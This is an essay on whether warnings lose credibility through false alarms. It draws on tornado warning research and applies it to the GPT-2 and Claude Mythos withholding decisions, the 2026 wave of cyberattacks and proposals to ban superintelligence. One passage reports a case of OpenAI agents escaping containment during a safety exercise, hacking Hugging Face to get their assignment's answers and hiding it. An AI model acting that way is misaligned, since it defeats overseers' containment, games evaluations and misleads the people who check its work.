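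The weather service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down, even when the forecaster had good evidence for it. When Trainor's team asked members of the public to define "false alarm", 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described a warning issued without good cause. A few of the second group thought forecasters had lied to them.

Tornado warnings take up people's time even if nobody loses trust. Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, which values that time at $2.7 billion annually. If three quarters of that time went on false alarms, they cost about $2 billion a year.

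### Deaths where false alarms are common

The best evidence that false alarms do harm comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009). They analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

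Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, not whether people ignored warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways their model did not account for. But even if false alarms caused all the extra deaths, forecasters would not save lives just by warning less often. Simmons and Sutter found that longer advance warning saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did, and concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other.

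After the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, forecasters issued fewer warnings, more tornadoes struck without one, and people had less time to shelter. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research suggesting that forecasters had begun to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning, to avoid false alarms.

### What people did after a warning

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in 17 counties, each within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning, and completed 804 interviews. They asked what people had done and how common false alarms were in their area, then compared the answers with each county's official false alarm ratio over three years.

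Nearly two thirds of the respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). In most of these counties, more than half of the warnings had been false alarms. The official false alarm ratio predicted whether people acted on the warning, but their own impressions did not. In the researchers' model, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing.

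The researchers urge caution about this result, with good reason. The response rate was only 11%, and almost a third of the respondents were over 65. Each county has a single official ratio, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different values of it, and one or two unusual counties could have produced the pattern. It is also unclear how a ratio that people do not notice could change what they do. Preparation mattered more, since having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting by as much as a ratio nearly 40 points higher did.

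Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in a larger group. They ran four online surveys in 2016 with 4,162 adults in twelve south-eastern states, the region with the most tornado deaths. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the true figure for their counties averaged about 87%. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were no less likely to say they had acted on a warning. At the 95% confidence level, the results allow for at most about a 6% drop in the odds of acting for each ten-percentage-point rise in the ratio, a third of the drop that Trainor's team estimated.

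People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting on warnings. Perhaps those who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take warnings more seriously. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38% said they would second-guess it. These answers are weak evidence, since people like to describe themselves as sensible and may misremember what they did. The actual share of warnings that were false alarms was also very high almost everywhere in the region. Almost a third of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been a false alarm, so the surveys provide little evidence about places where most warnings come true.

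Together, the studies support at most a modest cry-wolf effect. Simmons and Sutter's results suggest that false alarms lead to some deaths, and the two surveys conflict on whether they change behaviour. None of the three studies found that people stop listening altogether, although about three in four warnings are false alarms. Trujillo-Falcón, who studies weather warnings, told NPR Illinois in September 2026 (*Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?*) that the effect was weaker than one would expect, and that people tire of warnings because they are repetitive or ineffective, not necessarily because they are frequent.

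### Probabilities and explanations

If false alarms do reduce trust somewhat, forecasters can try to preserve it without warning less often. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), the psychologists LeClerc and Joslyn tested this in a laboratory. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), contains the details.

Students at the University of Washington decided each night whether to salt an imaginary town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 from a virtual budget, and leaving the roads unsalted cost $5,000 if they froze, so the break-even probability was 20%. Most students also got advice from a computer program. Depending on the group, the program recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and between 53% and 68% of its recommendations to salt turned out to be unnecessary. About half of the students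 with advice also saw the probability of freezing.

Raising the program's threshold from 20% to 30% cut false alarms from 64% to 60%, without significantly changing the students' decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. Showing them the probability improved their decisions. With a threshold of 20%, it cut the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for the best possible strategy. These students also followed the advice more often. The higher threshold cut false alarms by only four points, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from a larger cut. But students gave some of their highest trust ratings to the program with the 40% threshold, which had the fewest false alarms and often did not advise salting when it was worth the money. People may trust a warner who gives few false alarms because they do not count the warnings the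 warner failed to give.

Explaining a false alarm also seems to help. Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London, that people who understand why a false alarm happened are usually no less responsive to the next warning. But when false alarms are repeated, Mackie adds, people take fewer precautions over time against hazards with high false-alarm ratios. When Trainor's team wrote, the weather service had no system for telling the public that a warning had been a false alarm, or why.

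In Carnation, Washington, sirens meant to warn of a dam failure have sounded repeatedly when there was no danger. A resident told the magazine Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably a mistake. A few interviews cannot show how common this reaction is. But people have much better reason to distrust a siren that sounds when nothing is wrong than a forecaster who warned of a real storm.

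### The charge that AI safety advocates have cried wolf

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, told a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem". Companies kept releasing AI systems that did not end the world, he said, and people were starting to discount the warnings. This combines two separate claims, that the advocates have a record of failed predictions and that the public trusts them less.

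Soon afterwards, a writer who supports the AI safety movement tested the first claim by checking several published accusations of crying wolf. None cited a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since failed. An open call on Twitter for examples also produced none that met the writer's standard. Three of the best-known warnings, including the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, gave no date for a disaster. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, expected smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043.

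The closest cases were about rules. The non-profit The Future Society proposed in 2023 that models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations should count as potential threats to human existence if their goals went badly wrong. Meta had already released such a model for anyone to download. The protest group StopAI reportedly called for deleting every model above that size because any of them might cause extinction, and then removed the demand from its website, but the writer could not confirm this. Other replies cited GPT-2, a language model that its developer at first withheld for fear of misuse, not extinction.

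The writer rightly argues that a call for regulation is not a prediction of disaster. But the writer accepts that people still lose credibility when they set a threshold below models already in use without catastrophe.

This search is weak evidence that the warners have a good record. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the open call, many of them probably sympathetic to AI safety, and the writer set a high bar for what counted. The search could also find only predictions that were specific enough to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, has repeatedly refused to say when he expects a catastrophe, so a search like this cannot find a failed prediction from him. It also excluded exaggerated reports about existing models. One AI researcher complained to the writer that a popular Twitter account had made a laboratory experiment sound as if a model had tried to escape in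 the real world, though another reader thought the account had summarised the researcher's words fairly.

More forecasts with specific dates are now available. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario in which AI far surpasses human ability around the end of 2027, so critics will soon be able to check it. The writer who ran the search conceded that if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not appeared within ten years, it would be fair to say the movement had cried wolf.

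There is less evidence for Roose's second claim. Researchers do not appear to have tracked trust in people who warn about AI the way they have tracked responses to tornado warnings. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. People evidently did not stop worrying about AI after two years of new models and no catastrophe. But they may be worried about jobs or misinformation while ignoring talk of extinction.

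### Where the comparison with tornadoes fails

Tornado warnings and warnings about AI both concern severe but uncertain harms, so even a careful warner will often seem to have been wrong, as Grace's argument about wolves implies. The tornado research gives some reason to doubt that people will stop listening as a result, but it is much weaker evidence of how long they would stay patient with warnings about AI.

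People can check a tornado warning within about an hour, and one warning in four comes true. These correct warnings, and news coverage of the damage, probably help forecasters keep the public's trust. A warning of extinction cannot earn trust this way, because nobody would survive to see that it was correct. People who make such warnings can only build a record on smaller predictions, such as when AI will reach a certain ability or what kinds of misbehaviour tests will find.

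In 2023 one worried observer of the AI safety movement argued that if dangerous AI was more than ten years away, that year's alarm would look silly by 2028, and political leaders would be hardest to persuade just as the risk became acute. Some readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive and disturbing things, so people would not dismiss the earlier warnings. Another expected AI's benefits to make it seem harmless. Tornado research cannot settle this disagreement, because tornado warnings do not stay in effect for years.

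Responding to a tornado warning may also take only twenty minutes in the basement, and it protects the people who do it. Companies asked to pause AI development are more like the shepherd's neighbours, and they may lose patience after far fewer false alarms than a family taking shelter would.

Probabilities are also harder to use as a remedy with AI risk. The students in LeClerc's experiment could rely on a 30% chance of frost because forecasters can check their methods against thousands of past nights. Nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction that way. The writer who searched for failed predictions still advised warners to stress their uncertainty, and a reader objected that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. The experiment is slight evidence against this objection, because students who saw the odds were more likely to follow the advice, but their only decision was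 whether to salt a road.

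## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos: two models withheld as dangerous

A warning about one AI model is easier to check than a warning of extinction, because people eventually get to use that model or a similar one. OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 from the public in February 2019, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Critics accused both companies of exaggerating the danger.

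### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and the model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It instead published a version with less than a tenth of the parameters, called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right.

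The better-known phrase, "too dangerous to release", came from news coverage. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* noted the flurry of such stories at the time. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributed the phrase to OpenAI. The two claims need very different evidence, because a few samples of GPT-2's writing were enough to show that somebody could misuse it, but not that the public should never have it.

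OpenAI did invite the stronger reading by holding the model back. EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that month about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

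### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI began publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time while it watched for misuse, a plan it called a staged release. It published a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

OpenAI found very little misuse of GPT-2. Its August report listed no malicious uses of the versions then available, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. The fear of misuse had some basis, because OpenAI's research partners found that the model's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and very difficult to detect. But when the full model came out, The Verge (2019) reported that OpenAI had still seen "no strong evidence of misuse". In a Cornell University survey that OpenAI cited, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the half-sized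 version.

The delay had little to do with this. By August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the full model, and in November it acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since the summer. It kept to its schedule anyway, so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release to study. If GPT-2 had been as dangerous as the headlines suggested, serious harm should have followed once anybody could download it or something larger. Nobody reported any, although this kind of misuse is hard to detect because a spam message carries no record of the program that wrote it.

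The delay also did little harm. Researchers had the smaller versions to work with, and two recent graduates rebuilt the full model that summer with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. Some other groups copied OpenAI's caution. According to OpenAI's six-month review, Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar model. Researchers therefore waited for more than one model, though nobody seems to have estimated what they lost.

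In the break-even formula, the cost of the precaution (C) and the fraction of the risk it removed (e) were both close to zero. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, similarly thought in 2019 that the staged release did little good because others could easily copy the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

OpenAI's written warning about GPT-2 was justified, since people could misuse the model and OpenAI had shown how well it wrote. The version in the headlines was a false alarm, and it probably hurt the credibility of later warnings more than the nine-month delay in releasing the full model hurt research, because people remember the headlines.

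### Anthropic's claim about Mythos

For years after GPT-2, laboratories tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, rather than withholding them as OpenAI had done. Jack Clark, who had explained GPT-2's staged release to the US Congress in 2019 as OpenAI's policy director, left the company and co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public for the time being.

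Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and building exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected these abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

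Anthropic published far more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in video software where an automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. On a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model had built two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181.

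Anthropic gave the model to a coalition, Project Glasswing, which was to use it only for defence. The eleven named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It planned to test safeguards on a less dangerous model first, then release models as capable as Mythos widely.

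Some independent experts thought Anthropic's caution was reasonable. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written reports of flaws had been obviously bad until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that the caution was warranted.

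Others worried about who got access. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* called the restriction excessive and probably counterproductive for long-term security. Most of the named partners were among the world's largest technology companies, and a small software firm outside the coalition had to defend itself without Mythos. According to Lawfare, the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 companies, but did not object to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anybody could use.

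### The charge of hype and Epoch AI's review

The skeptics' best argument was GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and was released without catastrophe. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* made a different point with an analogy to bicycle theft. AI gives thieves better lock cutters, but many bicycles have flimsy locks or none, so thieves already had plenty to steal.

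In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding flaws and building exploits as separate skills.

Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests of exploit-building into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. If progress had followed the trend, models would have reached that level around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Epoch AI also found that the models had looked equal because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and because several tests were too easy to distinguish them.

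The evidence about finding flaws was less clear, because no good test of that skill existed. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise is weaker support for Anthropic than it appears, because the partners had also begun searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised.

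Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for moving data over the internet, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than the AI tools he had used before. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and several AI tools had already examined it, so there was probably little left to find. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

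Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were not just hype and that, if they spread widely, companies would have to repair their software much faster to prevent many more successful attacks. On this evidence, Anthropic had described a real jump in one skill but had probably credited the model with some results of a costly search in the other. The warning was not a false alarm, because the evidence supported the danger Anthropic described, though it could not show how severe the harm would be.

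### From restricted access to open weights

Two days before the review came out, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI still described wide availability as a possibility, so the June release had not given everyone these abilities. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a commentary on Fable 5, Anthropic's model for the general public, suggested releasing Mythos 5 first to Project Glasswing's members, then to all security teams, and finally to everyone once programmers had repaired the most important software.

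A critic could find it odd that Anthropic withheld a model as dangerous in April and released a stronger one nine weeks later. Anthropic could answer that its partners had used those weeks to repair software, and that it had said from the start that wider release would follow.

Other developers were catching up in any case. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States jointly warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these abilities from criminals. A few days later Mallett (2026), in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, reported on a Chinese model said to match Mythos at spotting flaws.

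By early September the Chinese company Zhipu AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. The restriction on Mythos had therefore delayed public access to similar capabilities by about five months, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate that public models trail the best ones by a few months.

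Anthropic published a warning about GLM-5.3 on 29 September, and a week later nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Critics could now accuse Anthropic of raising two false alarms, one about its own model and one about a competitor's. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to discourage people from using a free rival to its products, though that does not make the warning wrong.

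### Lambert's verdict in early October

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has long defended open-weight models. In his April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he criticised calls to restrict them but accepted that the danger to computer systems was more tangible than the dangers people had earlier feared from open models.

On 6 October, Lambert went further, as he later recounted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought existing security problems would have accelerated, with more incidents but no sudden leap. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought had crossed the same threshold of ability. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign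 that much had changed. He said that the people warning about open models had in effect made a testable prediction, and that it was failing.

The argument has two weaknesses that readers could have seen that day. A month is a short time in which to detect harm, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool, victims need time to discover a break-in, and many never announce it. The comparison also leaves out the work of defenders. Glasswing's members had been repairing software for about five months by September, whereas an open release in April would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day. Even if GLM-5.3 had done no harm, that would be little evidence of what Mythos would have done if released in April.

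Lambert's case allows for some danger, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written that summer, argued that governments should act on the danger of AI takeover before any harm appears, since a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready. That reason for acting early does not apply to criminals who hack with open models. The damage might run to billions of dollars, but people would see it and could respond. Officials could safely relax the recombinant DNA rules in stages for the same reason, although they could also tighten those rules again, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

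### Black October

Two weeks after Lambert's post, researchers revealed two flaws, about ten years old, that they had found with the help of AI models in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) describes what followed. On 21 October the US government's cybersecurity agency said that it had not yet seen anybody exploit the flaws. Five days later it listed them as under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. Several European governments had already taken websites offline.

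Security experts named the month "Black October", and many blamed AI for the wave of incidents. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit but had not sped up repairs. He thought this imbalance could be temporary, since AI might one day install repairs automatically. Lake also found that some of the month's incidents resulted from human error.

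At the end of November, The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli cybersecurity firms face unprecedented demand amid AI-driven hack wave* carried a Reuters survey of 16 firms that respond to breaches, sell security technology or insure against attacks. Many of them estimated that breaches had increased by 30% to 100%. EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) also reported on firms that had seen little change. The table gives a selection.

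| Firm | Incidents in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times the number in October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | 72% above October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | 60% above October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but serious cases flat |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% above October 2025 |
| Sophos | Close to the previous year's level |
| Huntress | Close to the previous year's level |

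Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reported that breaches had doubled, the highest figure among the sixteen firms surveyed. The firms are not a random sample, and they use different baselines. Most sell protection against attacks, so they benefit when people are afraid. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, nevertheless challenged the claim that AI-assisted hackers had overrun defenders, saying that the growth was in less severe break-ins. Sophos billed 23% more hours although its number of incidents hardly changed, perhaps because each case took longer.

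Insurers have a better record of losses, because customers file claims when they expect to be paid. Sano (2026), in *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers*, reports that Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claims in October and that Sompo received 2.5 times its average for the previous year. Neither company had yet lost significant earnings, and Tokio Marine expected its losses to stay within the level assumed in its annual plan.

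In the United States, clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). The difference is too large to be chance, but the October period included the rush to exploit PHP, so it probably overstates the lasting increase. The article also includes a forecast that insurers' worldwide income from cyber policies will grow by 10% in 2027, to $18.3 billion. Analysts who expected ruinous losses would probably have forecast much higher prices.

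The month's most spectacular loss, the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is weak evidence about Mythos or GLM-5.3. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports the company's account that the thieves deceived its engineers with fake job interviews and used one of its own AI tools. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, blames North Korea and expects AI to make such thefts worse soon. As Semafor's comparison with unlocked bicycles suggests, a thief who can trick an employee does not need an undiscovered flaw.

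It is hard to say how much of the rest was due to AI. Marsh's head of cyber insurance for the US and Canada attributed a "significant number" of incidents to it. The British prime minister said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and Switzerland confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful. But claims were rising before anyone had Mythos, so part of the increase in October 2026 would have happened anyway. American insurers recorded more than 56,000 cyber claims in 2025, 20% more than the year before.

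### Lambert's revision

Within three weeks, Lambert was publicly doubting his view. In the podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), he and a colleague discussed whether they had been wrong, and on 30 October he published a longer answer. He largely stood by his earlier post but was "nervous about it", and said he was not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he described as an expensive change in how the whole industry handles software. He thought people who had already expected a difficult period might still call it fine, but that the word was too mild for everyone else. He also gave more credit to the members of the AI safety community who had predicted a new era of instability in measured terms.

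Lambert still thought that some of the April warnings had gone too far. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Lambert also quoted Anthropic's line about severe fallout as an exaggeration. He found the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, although the chaos had so far reached only people who run large digital services.

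Wiblin's claim has held up worst. For about three months, anybody has been able to download a model with similar skill at building exploits. This has been expensive and exhausting for security teams, but well short of a disaster. That does not fully refute him, because his claim was about criminals getting the model in April, before the repairs.

Anthropic's claim is harder to fault. It expected these abilities to spread soon, and they did within five months. It said only that the fallout "could be severe", and government websites going offline in several countries is arguably severe. But "could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome, so Anthropic deserves less credit for being right than if it had said how many attacks it expected and by when.

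Judgments of Mythos changed during 2026. In May, skeptics could point to GPT-5.5, which was on sale to anyone and had caused no catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI's index showed that the gap in skill was real. In early October Lambert could still describe the warnings as a failed prediction, but by the end of the month insurers were counting claims at multiples of the usual number. If defenders catch up over the next year, as Yang thinks they may, the autumn of 2026 may in hindsight look like a brief and survivable surge. A serious attack on a power grid or a hospital network would make it look worse. None of this affects whether the April warning was justified, because the evidence for it already existed in April.

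Whether the restriction did more good than harm depends on the outcome, which can be estimated for the United States. If releasing open weights in April had brought forward a 50% rise in American cyber claims by five months, it would have added about 12,000 claims at the 2025 rate (56,000 × 5/12 × 0.5). If AI accounts for only a fifth of such a rise, the figure drops to about 2,300. The restriction also kept small firms, for five months, from using the model to check their own software, and nobody has measured that harm. Lambert thinks open models help to balance attack and defence. If he is right, the net benefit is smaller still.

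The estimate also leaves out the repairs that Glasswing's members made during those months, which may have been the main benefit of the delay. The repairs were incomplete, since the PHP flaws had survived half a year of that effort. To find out what the repairs achieved, researchers could compare break-ins through software that the partners had checked with break-ins through similar software that nobody had checked. The unchecked programs would be the comparison group, as Italy was in the argument over Y2K. Much of the information needed is already in the public records of flaws that Epoch AI used.

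## Proposals to pause AI and the benefits a pause would delay

OpenAI voluntarily held back GPT-2 for a few months, and Anthropic did the same with Mythos. Other people have called for a halt that would bind every leading developer at once. If such a halt were unnecessary, it could lead to a far greater loss of benefits than those delays did.

### The six-month pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would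 use the time to write shared safety rules that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute counts 31,810 signatories.

The safety standard was strict, but the proposed pause was narrow. The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. People could have kept using ChatGPT during the pause.

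No pause followed. Companies trained much larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. One signatory, Elon Musk, now runs an AI company. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Musk as saying he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. It also reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. Neither would have to act on these offers while others continue.

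Nobody paused in response to the letter, so customers got the next models as soon as companies had them ready. Calls for an AI pause have therefore delayed very few benefits so far. By contrast, German households breathed more coal smoke and Japanese girls missed their vaccinations because governments acted on warnings. Skeptics are mainly concerned about what would happen if a government also acted on a call to pause AI.

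### From a pause to a ban

The institute's next major appeal, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates and well-known figures from the political left and right. The total later passed 134,000, but no government imposed the prohibition.

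The pause proposed in 2023 would have lasted at least six months. The 2025 statement set two conditions for lifting its prohibition but no date, and it did not name anyone to judge when the conditions had been met. Japan's health ministry suspended its HPV vaccine recommendation on similar terms, and the suspension lasted almost nine years. An open-ended prohibition is easier to defend if the danger is extinction, because lifting it too early could be fatal. But if the danger turns out to be small, an open-ended prohibition never requires anyone to acknowledge it.

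In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, went further and proposed a law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would permanently ban developing superintelligence and halt work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

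In their announcement, the sponsors cited an incident involving OpenAI's agents. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand of the agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thought catastrophe was the most likely result of the present course.

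The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait, which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three others: the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concluded that the bill would outlaw models already in use, which is hard to dispute given the sponsors' description of those models.

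Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has often criticised the AI companies, does not support the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says he thinks a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thinks the bill focuses too much on hypothetical risks. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and he wants an AI agency.

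Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He said it might attract some Republicans.

### What the two proposals would have delayed

Economists had measured some benefits of AI by the time of the 2023 letter. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. An assistant built on an early OpenAI model raised the number of problems the agents solved per hour by about 14%, and new staff gained the most. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases. Those with access to ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work higher.

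Neither tool was more powerful than GPT-4, so a pause would have left both gains in place. It would have delayed benefits that needed a larger model, such as Mythos Preview's discovery of old software flaws, but it would also have delayed criminals' access to the same skills. Nobody appears to have measured how much of AI's benefit since 2023 depended on larger models, so the loss from a six-month pause is unknown. Some of that loss would have been temporary, since companies could have kept buying chips and improving their methods during the pause and then caught up.

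The 2026 bill would take away more benefits because it would reach models that people already use. Programmers can use a model's hacking skill to find flaws before criminals do, and banning that skill would have ended Project Glasswing's repairs. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The bill would still allow a narrow tool with none of its listed traits, but many people do their office work with general models, which do have listed traits. Enforcement would also be uneven, because an American company would have to withdraw its model while anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 would still have it.

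### Bostrom's comparison of two life expectancies

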